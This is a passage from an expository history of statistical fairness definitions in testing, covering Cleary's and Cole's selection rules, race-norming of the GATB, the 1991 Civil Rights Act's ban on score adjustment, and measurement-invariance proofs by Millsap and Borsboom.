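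Under unqualified individualism, an institution should predict each person's performance from all the information it has, including race or sex if they improve the prediction, and select the people with the highest predicted performance. This position supports the regression definition with separate equations for each group, and Einhorn and Bass's rule when the aim is to select people who will reach a pass mark.

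Qualified individualism also favors selecting people by predicted performance, but forbids using race or sex even when they would improve the prediction. It therefore uses one equation and one cutoff for everyone. Where the groups share a regression line, as in Case B, it leads to the same decisions as the regression definition.

Supporters of quotas believe that each group is entitled to a fair share of the places, so they must decide what a fair share is. It could be the group's share of the applicants, of the population or, as in Thorndike's rule, of the people who would succeed. Cole's rule also adjusts the number of places for each group, but she justifies this by the claims of individual applicants rather than those of groups.

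The table compares these positions in three situations that differ only in how far the minority's average performance falls below the majority's. The gap is zero in Case A, half a standard deviation in Case B and one standard deviation in the third.

| Minority places out of 100 | Case A | Case B | Full gap in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified individualism | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Qualified individualism | 4 | 4 | 4 |
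| Quota by share of applicants | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Constant ratio rule | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| Conditional probability rule | 20 | 16 | 13 |

Neither kind of individualism consistently favors the minority. In Case A, a college that ignores group membership passes over 16 minority applicants who have better prospects than the majority applicants it admits in their place, and it ends up with about one fewer successful student. When the minority's performance is a standard deviation lower, a college that ignores group membership admits four minority applicants whom the unqualified individualist would reject.

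A qualified individualist also has to decide how to treat information that stands in for race. A college that removes race from its equation can still use an applicant's neighborhood or school, and a statistical procedure that searches for the best predictors will tend to select such substitutes. Potthoff proposed finding out which characteristics explain the difference between two groups' regression lines, which is one way to separate useful information from a disguised use of race.

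Measurement error poses a difficulty for unqualified individualism. Robert Linn and Charles Werts pointed out in 1971 that an unreliable test can produce different regression lines for two groups even when the underlying ability predicts performance in the same way in both. Suppose that one unit of true ability raises performance by half a unit in both groups, that the minority averages one unit lower in ability, and that 20% of the variation in scores within each group is random error. At any given score, minority members then perform 0.1 units worse on average than majority members, because their scores are more likely to have been raised by random error. The unqualified individualist must therefore set the minority's cutoff a quarter of a unit higher. This cutoff follows from the best available prediction, but it puts minority members at a disadvantage because of random error in the test.

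Cole would answer individualists of both kinds that they consider only the institution's interest in selecting successful people and ignore the capable applicant's claim to an equal chance. A capable applicant who happens to score badly gains nothing from knowing that the college made the best prediction it could.

But Cole's rule disadvantages other applicants. Under her cutoffs in Case B, a minority applicant who scores 0.40 and has a 59% chance of success is selected, while a majority applicant who scores 0.75 and has a 67% chance is rejected. The rejected applicant may also be capable, and also has a right to fair treatment. Since no one knows in advance who would succeed, the choice is between equal chances of selection for applicants with the same predicted chance of success and equal chances for those who would in fact succeed. Hunter and Schmidt's classification shows that this disagreement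 is moral but does not resolve it.

Camilli (2006), in *Test fairness*, adds a view outside all three positions. Some people think equal opportunity requires that children have similar conditions in which to develop their talents, as well as fair competition between applicants. On that view, unqualified individualism gives no moral reason to change society. Cole's rule does not meet this demand either, because someone who cannot reach the pass mark has no claim under her rule, even if they might have reached it with better schooling.

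### The end of the debate

By 1976, several of the people who had proposed or analyzed rules agreed that statistics could not choose among them. Thorndike had written in 1974 that "one's value system is deeply involved" in judging whether a test's use is fair. In the March issue, Linn argued in *In Search of Fair Selection Procedures* that the models contain implicit values, which researchers should deal with explicitly. Cronbach's title, *Equity in Selection: Where Psychometrics and Political Philosophy Meet*, was consistent with his earlier work with Gleser, in which a test's worth depended on how people valued the results of using it.

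Flaugher (1977), in *The Many Definitions of Test Bias*, drew a similar conclusion from research on selection models and criterion bias, which he thought was leading researchers to examine their own values. He was disappointed by research on other topics, such as whether tests have different validities for different groups and whether the content of particular questions is biased.

No comparable burst of new quantitative definitions of fairness followed the March 1976 issue, but research on them continued. Petersen's utility article appeared that winter, Lewis compared three of the rules in 1979, and Cahan and Gamliel were still correcting Thorndike's rule in 2006. Hutchinson and Mitchell therefore go too far when they write that this research seems to have come to a halt immediately after the issue.

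One reason was that the definitions conflicted and there was no agreed basis for choosing among them. Petersen and Novick also believed that rules about group parity could sanction the discrimination they were meant to correct. They and their allies wanted to discuss directly how much compensation disadvantaged people should receive, and thought the search for a fair formula distracted from that question. Their alternative, however, required institutions to state how much more they valued one group's success than another's, and publishing such numbers would have drawn objections from every side.

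Testing specialists also had a more tractable problem to work on, which was bias in individual test questions. In 1979 Janice Scheuneman proposed a method for detecting it, which developed into the study of differential item functioning. On this approach, a question is unbiased if people of the same ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their group. In practice, researchers usually measure ability by the score on the whole test, so a test publisher can check every question with data it already has, without following applicants into college or work. However, the method does not determine how institutions should use the scores.

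In 1989 Cole contributed a paper, *Judging Test Use for Fairness*, to a U.S. Commission on Civil Rights consultation on testing. She was by then an executive vice president of the Educational Testing Service. In 2001 she looked back on some thirty years of research and called the results "ultimately disappointing". Researchers had found no generally accepted way to tell whether a test is fair, no statistic that could settle whether a single question is fair, and no clear procedures for avoiding unfairness. She added that measurement specialists and the general public often had different ideas of fairness.

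The philosophical question also remained open. In Dorans and Cook's *Fairness in Educational Assessment and Measurement* (2016), Rebecca Zwick and Neil Dorans used theories of distributive justice, which concern how a society should divide benefits and burdens, to examine real disputes about testing. One of their examples is a suit that civil rights organizations filed in 1999 on behalf of more than 750 Black, Latino and Filipino American applicants to the University of California, Berkeley. The plaintiffs complained that the university gave too much weight to admissions test scores and favored students who had taken Advanced Placement courses, which their own schools were less likely to offer. Under the 2003 settlement, Berkeley agreed to judge each applicant's achievements in light of their circumstances and to report its admissions figures by ethnic group to the plaintiffs' lawyers for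 five years.

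## Error rates in practice: a government job test, the SAT and the law

While psychologists argued over the fairness rules proposed by Thorndike, Cole and others, employers needed a standard they could use. The federal government and the testing profession both adopted versions of the regression definition. In 1989, a committee of the National Academies recommended adjusting scores on a federal job test because the test wrongly rejected capable minority workers more often than capable white ones. Congress outlawed the adjustment in 1991.

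### The Uniform Guidelines and the Standards

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to success on the job, and both excluded Black applicants disproportionately. The Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids such requirements unless they are related to job performance, even if the employer does not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact.

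In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, now part of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to *An Overview of the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, employers had often rejected minority applicants because of scores that nobody had shown to be related to success at work.

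The Guidelines first compare selection rates. The agencies generally treat a group's rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the most successful group's rate. In Case B, the single cutoff gives the minority a selection rate 18% as high as the majority's. Thorndike's rule raises this figure to 62%. Cole's rule, which gives capable applicants in both groups an equal chance of selection, raises it to 78%, still just short of four fifths.

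An employer whose test has an adverse impact can defend it with a study of the test's validity, and the technical standards for such studies in the Code of Federal Regulations cover fairness. A test may be unfair if one group characteristically scores lower and the gap in scores does not correspond to a gap in job performance. The employer checks whether members of the group perform better or worse on the job than members of other groups with the same scores. This is essentially Cleary's comparison, and Case B passes it. An employer that finds unfairness may replace the test or change its use so that the chance of selection is compatible with the chance of success on the job. The second option is closer to Guion's idea. The procedure does not require the employer to calculate how many capable people the test rejects.

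Three associations of psychologists, education researchers and testing specialists jointly publish the profession's own rules, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*, another chapter of the National Academies' 1989 report, quotes the 1985 edition, in which researchers look for selection bias by "judging whether the regressions differ among identifiable groups". The differences it lists include the spread of outcomes around the line as well as the line's slope and height, so it also covers Einhorn and Bass's concern that performance may be harder to predict in one group. In the 2014 edition, comparing regression lines is still the way to look for bias in prediction.

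The Guidelines are now close to repeal. The Justice Department dropped disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations in December 2025. In June 2026 its Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), told the EEOC that the Guidelines were unlawful because they pressed employers to make decisions based on race. It objected particularly to the validation rules, which list 34 essential items of documentation for a study that compares scores with job performance. It said that aptitude tests and SAT scores are presumptively job-related, and that an employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose.

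OPM, the federal personnel office, then removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. By October the EEOC had sent its own proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC plans to issue the final rule in November 2026 and put it into effect in January 2027, according to its timetable, published in the National Law Review.

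Repeal would not end lawsuits, because disparate impact is also in the statute. In SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, an employment lawyer says that private plaintiffs can still sue and that courts continue to cite the Guidelines. But if employers no longer need validity studies, they will have less reason to collect test scores and performance ratings for the same workers, and both are needed to calculate a regression line or a false negative rate.

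### Within-group scoring

The U.S. Employment Service, part of the Labor Department, supplied state job offices with the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which measures cognitive, perceptual and psychomotor abilities. By 1980 its researchers had concluded that the test helped predict performance in almost every job and that wider use would raise productivity. But Black applicants averaged about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. Linda Gottfredson's *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994) recounts that the service feared employers would avoid a test with such a large disparate impact.

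Its solution was within-group scoring, also known as race-norming. A job office converted each applicant's raw score into a percentile among people of the same group, using separate tables for Black, Hispanic and "other" applicants. For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 became a percentile of 79 for a Black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else. The office then referred applicants to employers in order of these percentiles.

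Employers received the percentiles without the applicants' group membership. In another family of jobs, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with a raw score of 327 could both be at the 70th percentile, and an employer might assume that they had done equally well. Job offices did not tell applicants about the separate tables either, which the National Academies' committee called deceptive.

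The Justice Department regarded the system as reverse discrimination and threatened to sue. In 1986 the Employment Service agreed not to extend it until a committee of the National Academies had examined it.

The committee first checked the GATB against the regression definition, using its 72 studies of Black and nonminority workers. The slopes of the two groups' regression lines differed significantly, at the 5% level, in only two studies, fewer than chance would produce. Individual studies were too small to detect modest differences, so the committee also compared the direction of the differences across all 72. The line was steeper for nonminority workers in 47 studies and for Black workers in 25, so small differences probably existed. A common equation was somewhat more likely to overpredict Black workers' performance than to underpredict it, especially at high scores. The GATB was therefore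 not biased against Black workers by the profession's definition.

### The carpenters

The committee showed what this definition leaves out with a study of 136 working carpenters, 91 white and 45 Black, who had taken the GATB and whose supervisors had rated their work. The committee chose a passing score for the test and a minimum rating that counted as good work.

| | Passed the test | Failed the test | Total |
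|---|---|---|---|
| White, good work | 60 | 11 | 71 |
| White, poor work | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Black, good work | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Black, poor work | 5 | 24 | 29 |

Among the good workers, 11 of 71 white carpenters failed the test, or 15%, compared with eight of 16 Black carpenters, or 50%. Among the poor workers, nine of 20 white carpenters passed, or 45%, compared with five of 29 Black carpenters, or 17%. On these figures the test favors white workers in both groups, because the good ones are less likely to fail than good Black workers and the poor ones are more likely to pass than poor Black workers.

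An employer comparing carpenters with the same test result would instead conclude that the test was unfair to whites, because the Black carpenters were less likely to be good workers. Among those who passed, 87% of the white carpenters and 62% of the Black carpenters did good work. Among those who failed, half of the white carpenters and a quarter of the Black carpenters did. The committee called the test predictively unfair to whites and, on the same data, "performance-biased against black workers".

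Thorndike's rule and its converse also disagree about this table.

| | White | Black | Favored group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed the test | 15% | 50% | White |
| Poor workers who passed the test | 45% | 17% | White |
| Good workers among those who passed | 87% | 62% | Black |
| Good workers among those who failed | 50% | 25% | Black |
| Number who passed ÷ number of good workers | 0.97 | 0.81 | White |
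| Number who failed ÷ number of poor workers | 1.10 | 1.10 | Neither |
| Correct classifications | 78% | 71% | White |

All of these calculations are correct. They can lead to different conclusions because 78% of the white carpenters and 36% of the Black carpenters did good work, and the test predicts only moderately well which carpenters did.

The exact percentages are less reliable. With only 16 good Black carpenters, a 95% confidence interval for the share who fail the test runs from about 25% to 75%. The cutoffs were arbitrary, and different cutoffs would give different error rates. The carpenters already had jobs, so they may differ from the applicants an employer would test.

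The supervisors' ratings matter just as much. Suppose three of the five Black carpenters who passed the test but received poor ratings were actually good workers. The success rate among Black carpenters who passed would rise from 62% to 85%, almost the same as the white rate, and the apparent unfairness to whites would nearly disappear. The false negative rate for Black carpenters would still be 42%.

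### Seymour's criticism and the committee's conclusion

Richard Seymour of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had examined GATB data for 47 jobs and found the same pattern as among the carpenters. The test would have screened out many more of the successful Black workers than of the successful white workers, and it would have passed a larger proportion of low-rated white workers than of low-rated Black workers. He called the result "an extreme degree of racial unfairness" and advised the government to stop using the GATB to refer applicants.

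Seymour also said that such tests "systematically under-predict black job performance" and overpredict that of whites. The committee corrected him. In the GATB data, Black workers performed about as well as white workers with the same score, or slightly worse. Seymour had found that Black workers scored lower than white workers with the same performance, which can happen without underprediction, as in Case B.

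However, the committee agreed with him that the result was unfair. It asked whether it was fair for minority applicants to bear more of the errors because more of them score low, and answered, "In the final analysis, we think not." It held that fair use of a test requires at least that the test's inadequacies not fall more heavily on groups already burdened by past and present discrimination.

Only part of the committee's argument is statistical, namely that capable members of a low-scoring group bear more of the errors. The committee gave the history of discrimination as its reason for helping Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants but not white applicants with equally low scores. It nevertheless described the unequal errors as scientific grounds for adjusting scores, and its critics focused on that claim.

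### Comparing the referral rules

The committee compared several ways of choosing which applicants to refer. Raw-score referral selects the applicants with the highest unadjusted scores. Within-group scoring, in the simplest case, adds m points to every minority score, where m is the gap between the groups' average scores. The committee's proposal, performance-based scoring, adds (1 − r²)m, where r is the test's validity. This is the average score gap between members of the two groups who perform equally well on the job.

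The two adjustments hardly differ for the GATB. At a validity of 0.3 and a gap of one standard deviation, the performance-based adjustment is 0.91 standard deviations and the within-group adjustment is 1. If an office refers 20% of majority applicants, it refers 20% of minority applicants under within-group scoring and about 18% under performance-based scoring. The committee slightly preferred within-group scoring because it is simpler, but thought performance-based scoring might be easier to defend in court because its adjustment shrinks as the test's validity rises.

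For its main comparison, the committee assumed a validity of 0.2 in both groups, a gap of 0.9 standard deviations, a common regression line and a majority referral rate of 20%. The first two columns below are the committee's figures. The others follow from the same assumptions, with a capable worker defined as one who would perform above the majority's average.

| | Correlation with performance, all applicants | Referral rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Success rate among those referred |
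|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, all three rules | | 20% | 24% | 16% | 61% |
| Minority, raw scores | 0.22 | 4% | 6% | 3% | 60% |
| Minority, within-group | 0.20 | 20% | 25% | 16% | 54% |
| Minority, performance-based | 0.20 | 19% | 24% | 15% | 54% |

Under raw scores, minority workers are referred at a fifth of the rate of majority workers, and a capable minority worker is about a quarter as likely to be referred as a capable majority worker. Either adjustment gives capable workers in the two groups nearly equal chances of referral. It also makes the false positive rates nearly equal, though this would not happen in general. But the referred minority workers are then somewhat less likely to do well than the referred majority workers.

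Within-group scoring reduces expected performance only slightly, because the gain from using a test is roughly proportional to its correlation with performance, which falls only from 0.22 to 0.20. The committee judged the adverse impact of raw scores to be "out of all proportion" to the performance they gained. In a second comparison, which used validities of 0.20 for the majority and 0.15 for the minority and allowed for overprediction, the correlation fell further, from 0.23 to 0.18. Such a drop matters little to an employer that hires one applicant in three, but more to one that hires one in ten or twenty.

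The Employment Service's older method, the only alternative that ignored race, was to set a minimum score and refer people above it at random. The committee rejected it because it cut the correlation to 0.13 or less and still referred minority applicants at a much lower rate than majority applicants.

The committee also considered the Golden Rule procedure, named after an insurance company that had sued Illinois and the Educational Testing Service over a licensing examination. Under the settlement, examiners chose, where possible, the questions on which Black and white candidates differed least. A committee member who had advised the state said the gap in scores narrowed only modestly. The committee expected the procedure to make tests less accurate for everyone, since it tends to remove questions of middle difficulty, which distinguish best between most candidates.

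The committee finally recommended that an office refer everyone who qualified on either raw or adjusted scores. In its example, an employer with two openings asks to see four of ten applicants. Using raw scores, the office would refer three white applicants and one Black applicant. Using within-group scores, it would refer one white applicant and three Black applicants. Under the combined plan it would refer all six, and the employer would choose among them. No white applicant would lose a referral, but those referred would face more competition for the job.

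The committee also wanted employers to see each applicant's estimated chance of above-average performance next to the within-group percentile. At a validity of 0.3, someone at the 16th percentile of all applicants has a 38% chance, and someone at the 84th has a 62% chance. Percentiles alone make the difference in their likely job performance look much larger than it is.

### Objections to score adjustment

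Most published responses from personnel researchers were hostile and accused the committee of presenting a political preference as science. Gottfredson, an education researcher at the University of Delaware, pointed out that the committee's idea of fairness came from Cole and Darlington, and that it had been criticized in 1976 by Petersen and Novick and by Hunter and Schmidt. The 1985 Standards endorsed the regression model of bias and left fairness aside as a social and political question. An unbiased test with imperfect validity will fail the committee's fairness criterion whenever the groups' average scores differ, so the committee could meet the criterion only by introducing a bias in favor of the lower-scoring group.

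Gottfredson also recalculated the carpenter example after an adjustment of about one standard deviation. Six of the eight good Black carpenters who had failed the test would now pass, but so would 12 more of the Black carpenters who did poor work.

| Black carpenters | Raw scores | Adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed the test | 50% | 13% |
| Poor workers who passed the test | 17% | 59% |
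| Good workers among those who passed | 62% | 45% |
| Correct classifications | 71% | 58% |

If an employer hired everyone who passed, Black carpenters would be 31 of the 100 people hired but 17 of the 26 poor workers. Gottfredson warned that being Black would then be strongly associated with being a poor worker. The committee had reported the benefit to capable workers in detail but said much less about these added false positives.

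Her example is extreme, because the share of good workers in the carpenter data is more than twice as high among whites as among Blacks. In the committee's main comparison, the groups' average performance differs by only 0.18 standard deviations, and adjustment leaves the minority's two error rates within about one percentage point of the majority's. The drawbacks of adjusting scores are greatest where the groups differ most in performance, so an employer would need to know that difference for each job before deciding whether to adjust.

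Another objection is that a white applicant with a low score is just as likely to suffer from the test's errors as a Black applicant with the same score, but receives no adjustment. Gottfredson added that the gains would go to higher-scoring Black and Hispanic applicants, not to the capable low scorers whom the committee wanted to help. This goes too far, because everyone the adjustment adds to the referral list scored below the raw-score cutoff, and in the main comparison just over half of them are capable workers. Still, capable people with the very lowest scores remain excluded.

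The critics also objected to treating all good workers as equally able. Good white workers tend to outperform good Black workers in such data, and a single pass mark hides this difference. This is a fair criticism of the carpenter table and Cole's rule, but not of the performance-based adjustment, which compares workers at each level of performance.

Researchers also argued that the committee had underestimated the GATB's validity because it assumed that supervisors' ratings were more reliable than they are and did not correct for the narrower range of scores among people already in jobs. If the true validity were 0.5, the performance-based adjustment would be 75% of the gap in scores instead of 91%, and within-group scoring would overcompensate.

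Gottfredson's most basic complaint was that the committee gave no weight to the individual rights of higher-scoring white and Asian applicants. Any adjustment that moves one applicant up the list moves someone with a higher score down. The combined plan partly met this complaint because it kept every raw-score referral. Gottfredson would have preferred an explicit calculation of the values of the four outcomes, like the one Petersen and Novick had proposed.

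### The ban of 1991

According to Gottfredson, many employers privately welcomed the committee's report because it seemed to let them avoid disparate impact while still using tests. EEOC staff began pressing several large companies to adjust their test scores. The committee's definition of fairness also entered the legislative history of the 1990 civil rights bill, which President George H. W. Bush vetoed. When the public learned of this language, the sponsors of the 1991 bill, who were already denying that it would create quotas, accepted a ban on score adjustments.

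The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits adjusting scores on employment tests, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out Thorndike's and Cole's rules when they require a separate cutoff for each group. It also rules out the regression definition and the equal risk rule when the groups' regression lines differ, although those rules often set a higher cutoff for the minority. Of Hunter and Schmidt's ethical positions, only qualified individualism, which ignores group membership, fits the law in every case.

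The same Act added disparate impact to the text of Title VII. A plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the plaintiff can win by identifying an equally effective alternative that has less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt. An employer may have to defend a test because its selection rates are unequal, but it is not allowed to adjust scores to equalize them.

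New Haven, Connecticut, faced this difficulty when white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that discarding them was itself discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

Employers can still choose a different test or add other predictors. Gottfredson suggested measures of personality traits, which can raise validity and reduce the gap for some jobs, though only slightly for the most complex ones. Banding treats scores as equal if measurement error could easily explain the difference between them. For the Wonderlic Personnel Test, a widely used short ability test with a reliability of 0.88, a band at the usual 95% level is 0.96 standard deviations wide, almost as wide as the average gap between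 Black and white test takers. An employer that prefers minority applicants within the band can therefore remove most of the disparity. Gottfredson regarded this as race-norming under another name. She noted that a higher score within the band still predicts better performance on average, even when the difference between two scores could be due to chance.

The 1991 ban covers employment tests but not college admissions, which were Cole's main concern. Colleges had more freedom to consider race until 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. A college that wants to reduce the difference in false negative rates between groups now has to do so mainly through its choice of predictors.

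### Adding the SAT to high school rank

In *The Case Against the SAT* (1988), James Crouse and Dale Trusheim compared admission on high school rank alone with admission on rank and SAT scores together. They argued that colleges would make mostly the same decisions either way, so the SAT adds little to the high school record, and that using it reduces the admission of Black and low-income applicants.

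An invented college shows how a second predictor can improve decisions overall and increase false negatives in one group. As in Case B, 400 majority and 100 minority applicants compete for 100 places, and the minority's average performance is half a standard deviation lower. The minority averages half a standard deviation lower on high school rank and a full standard deviation lower on the test. Within each group, rank has a validity of 0.5, the test has a validity of 0.4, and the two predictors correlate at 0.5. The best prediction of performance for the majority is then

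Ŷ = 0.4 × rank + 0.2 × test

and its validity is 0.53. The college uses this equation and one cutoff for everyone.

| | Rank alone | Rank and test |
|---|---|---|
| Successful students among the 100 admitted | 76 | 78 |
| Minority students admitted | 10 | 7 |
| False negative rate, majority | 65% | 64% |
| False negative rate, minority | 78% | 84% |
| Success rate among admitted majority students | 77% | 78% |
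| Success rate among admitted minority students | 66% | 72% |

With the test, the college admits about four more capable majority students and about two fewer capable minority students. The false negative rate falls slightly for the majority and rises for the minority, because the groups differ more on the test than in high school rank.

Adding the SAT is fairer by Cleary's definition. With rank alone, the majority's equation overpredicts minority performance by a quarter of a standard deviation, but with both predictors it overpredicts by only a tenth. The two groups' success rates among admitted students also move closer together. A college that followed Cole would still have to decide whether two more successful students in every hundred justify rejecting more of the minority applicants who could do the work.

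## Later proofs about test bias and equal accuracy

Cleary and her critics all judged a test by what people did later, such as the grades they earned. From the late 1970s, psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, increasingly compared scores with the ability behind them. They defined a test as biased if people of equal ability get different scores because of their group. They found that this definition generally conflicts with Cleary's when groups differ in ability, and that a test without this kind of bias still has different error rates in different groups.

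### Measurement invariance

*Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model*, a memo from the 1970s, divides studies of bias into those that use an external criterion, as Cleary's did, and those that use evidence inside the test. Nobody can observe ability directly, so internal studies infer it from the pattern of people's answers and call it a latent variable. A common model of the score is

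X = τ + λθ + ε

Here θ is ability and ε is random error. The intercept τ sets the general level of scores, and the loading λ is the number of points one more unit of ability adds. Measurement invariance means that people of equal ability have the same distribution of scores in every group. In this model, that requires the groups to have the same intercept, loading and spread of random error. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, argued that fairness in hiring and admissions requires all three. Differential item functioning, the method for finding biased questions, applies the same idea to one question at a time.

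Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, showed that researchers must test whether intercepts are equal as well as loadings, or they may overlook bias. Many researchers had believed that equal loadings were enough. But a test that takes five points off every member of one group lowers that group's intercept and leaves its loading unchanged, because an extra unit of ability still adds the same number of points.

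### The conflict with equal regression lines

In 1997 the psychometrician Roger Millsap proved that measurement invariance and Cleary's definition are incompatible when groups differ in the ability the test measures, apart from exceptions that Borsboom and colleagues call "esoteric".

The earlier example of an unreliable test shows why. Ability averages 0 in the majority and −1 in the minority, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The test's intercept (0) and loading (1) are the same for everyone, so it is measurement invariant. Its reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects ability, is 0.8.

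A high score is partly good luck, so the best estimate of a person's ability lies between the score and the average of the person's group, μ:

estimated ability = 0.8X + 0.2μ

This is a formula that Truman Kelley published in 1927. A majority member who scores 1 has an estimated ability of 0.8, and a minority member with the same score has 0.6. Since a unit of ability adds half a unit of performance, their predicted performances are 0.4 and 0.3. The same gap appears at every score, so the groups have two parallel regression lines, and the minority's is lower. If b is the effect of ability on performance and r is the reliability, the distance between the lines is

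b × (1 − r) × (μ₁ − μ₂)

This is zero only if ability has no effect on performance, the test measures ability perfectly or the groups have the same average ability.

To satisfy Cleary's definition, the test would have to lower every minority member's score by a quarter of a point. A minority member with a reported score of 1 would then have earned 1.25, which gives an estimated ability of 0.8, the same as for a majority member with a reported score of 1. Millsap noted in 2007 that a test maker could do this by adding questions biased against the lower-scoring group.

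The same reasoning applies to Case B, in which the groups share one regression line and the minority averages one standard deviation lower on the test. If the test has a reliability of 0.8 and performance depends on ability in the same way in both groups, minority members will score, on average, 0.2 standard deviations below majority members of equal ability. The test is therefore biased by the newer definition, although it is unbiased by Cleary's.

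This result depends on the assumption about performance. If minority members outperformed majority members of equal ability by 0.1 in the example, perhaps because they worked harder, a measurement-invariant test would have a single regression line. But that would be a coincidence, and the groups' lines would differ if the reliability or the gap in ability were different.

Borsboom and colleagues think psychologists should choose measurement invariance. Defining bias by regression lines means accepting a test as unbiased even if it gives people of equal ability different scores because of their ethnic background. The choice of criterion is also partly arbitrary, since a test might predict first-year grades equally well for two groups but not their grades three years later. However, an institution can check a regression line against its own records, whereas any finding about ability depends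 on a model of something nobody observes. A college also admits students for what they will do there, which includes more than the ability a test measures.

### Equal accuracy for unequal groups

Borsboom and colleagues then asked whether measurement invariance guarantees that a test works equally well for every group. They called a person suitable if their ability exceeds a threshold, so suitability does not depend on later performance. A test has selection invariance if four measures of accuracy are equal across groups: sensitivity (the true positive rate), specificity (one minus the false positive rate), positive predictive value, and negative predictive value (the share of rejected people who are unsuitable).

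Measurement invariance does not imply selection invariance. Several colleagues they asked expected it to, since measurement invariance gives two people of equal ability the same chance of acceptance. The measurement-invariant test in the example above is a counterexample. Suppose people with an ability above 0 are suitable and the test accepts everyone who scores above 0.

| | Majority | Minority |
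|---|---|---|
| Share suitable | 50% | 16% |
| Share accepted | 50% | 19% |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 78% |
| Positive predictive value | 85% | 67% |
| Specificity | 85% | 93% |
| Negative predictive value | 85% | 96% |
| Chance of being suitable at a score of 0 | 50% | 33% |

Borsboom and colleagues proved that if ability is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the group with the higher average always has higher sensitivity and positive predictive value, while the other group has higher specificity and negative predictive value. Case B has the same pattern, although its test satisfies Cleary's definition instead. The last row differs because in Case B people with the same score have the same chance of success.

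The proof considers a slight rise in a group's average ability, with its spread unchanged. More people are accepted, and more of the people accepted are suitable in absolute number. If ability is normally distributed, each of these two numbers grows at a percentage rate proportional to how far the average ability of the people it counts is above the group's average. Suitable accepted people have a higher average ability than all accepted people, because some accepted people are unsuitable. The number of suitable accepted people therefore grows faster, and the positive predictive value rises.

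Sensitivity rises for a similar reason. The test accepts abler people more often, so suitable people who are accepted are abler on average than suitable people in general. The results for specificity and negative predictive value follow from the same reasoning applied to people below the threshold.

The result is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every part of a population changes when the parts are combined. Borsboom and colleagues illustrate it with a police department that hires 80% of its applicants and a fire department that hires 30%, with the same rates for men and women. If 40 women and 10 men apply to the police, and 10 women and 40 men apply to the fire department, 35 of the 50 women get jobs but only 20 of the 50 men. In a selection test, levels of ability correspond to the departments. Suitable members of the lower-scoring group are more likely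 than those of the higher-scoring group to have abilities just above the threshold, where most of the test's errors occur.

In a second example, everyone is suitable, with an ability of either 1 or 2, and the test wrongly rejects 16% of people with ability 1 and 2% of people with ability 2. If 80% of the lower group have ability 1 and 80% of the higher group have ability 2, the test rejects 13% of the lower group and 5% of the higher group.

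To estimate the size of the effect, Borsboom and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size whose average abilities differed by one standard deviation. They accepted either the top 5% or the top 25% of scores, and counted a person as suitable if their ability was in the same top share. They varied the test's reliability from 0.70 to 1. Sensitivity differed between the groups by 5 to 10 percentage points, and this gap changed little across reliabilities below 1. The gap in positive predictive value widened as reliability fell, to as much as 20 points. The other two measures differed noticeably only when the top 25% were accepted.

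Borsboom and colleagues suggested that separate cutoffs could achieve selection invariance. This is too optimistic when the test is imperfect and the groups have different shares of suitable people. Separate cutoffs can equalize sensitivity but not all four measures, because an identity links the error rates to the base rate.

Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, corrected the 2008 paper's results for groups with unequal spreads, where the inequalities for specificity and negative predictive value were backwards. Groups with unequal spreads still differ on at least one pair of measures. The result depends on which group has the higher average when each average is measured from the threshold in units of that group's own spread. If that group also has the larger spread, it has the higher sensitivity and positive predictive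 value. If it has the smaller spread, the other group has the higher specificity and negative predictive value.

Heesen and Romeijn also proved the result without assuming normal distributions. Their proof assumes only that the chance of acceptance rises with ability and that both groups' distributions have the same shape, from a broad family that includes the normal, uniform and exponential distributions.

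### Testing more precisely near the cutoff

Some writers have proposed using group membership to improve the estimates of ability, as Kelley's formula does. In the example, this would give the minority a higher cutoff. Borsboom and colleagues quote the statistician Howard Wainer, who accepts this for a diagnosis, which should be as accurate as possible, but not for a contest, which should be as fair as possible. They agree with him but worry about a common cutoff. If people notice that more of the accepted minority members are unsuitable, prejudice may increase, which could harm the group's performance.

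The worry is about the share of accepted people who are unsuitable, which in the example is 33% for the minority and 15% for the majority. The false positive rate, which is the share of unsuitable people who are accepted, is instead lower for the minority, at 7% compared with 15% for the majority.

More reliable tests would reduce the differences, but test makers already make tests about as long as they can. Giving only the lower-scoring group a longer test would treat the groups differently and widen the gaps in specificity and negative predictive value. Borsboom and colleagues therefore proposed giving anyone who scores near the cutoff extra questions matched in difficulty to the cutoff. They called this the "dog bone" method because a plot of scores against ability would narrow in the middle.

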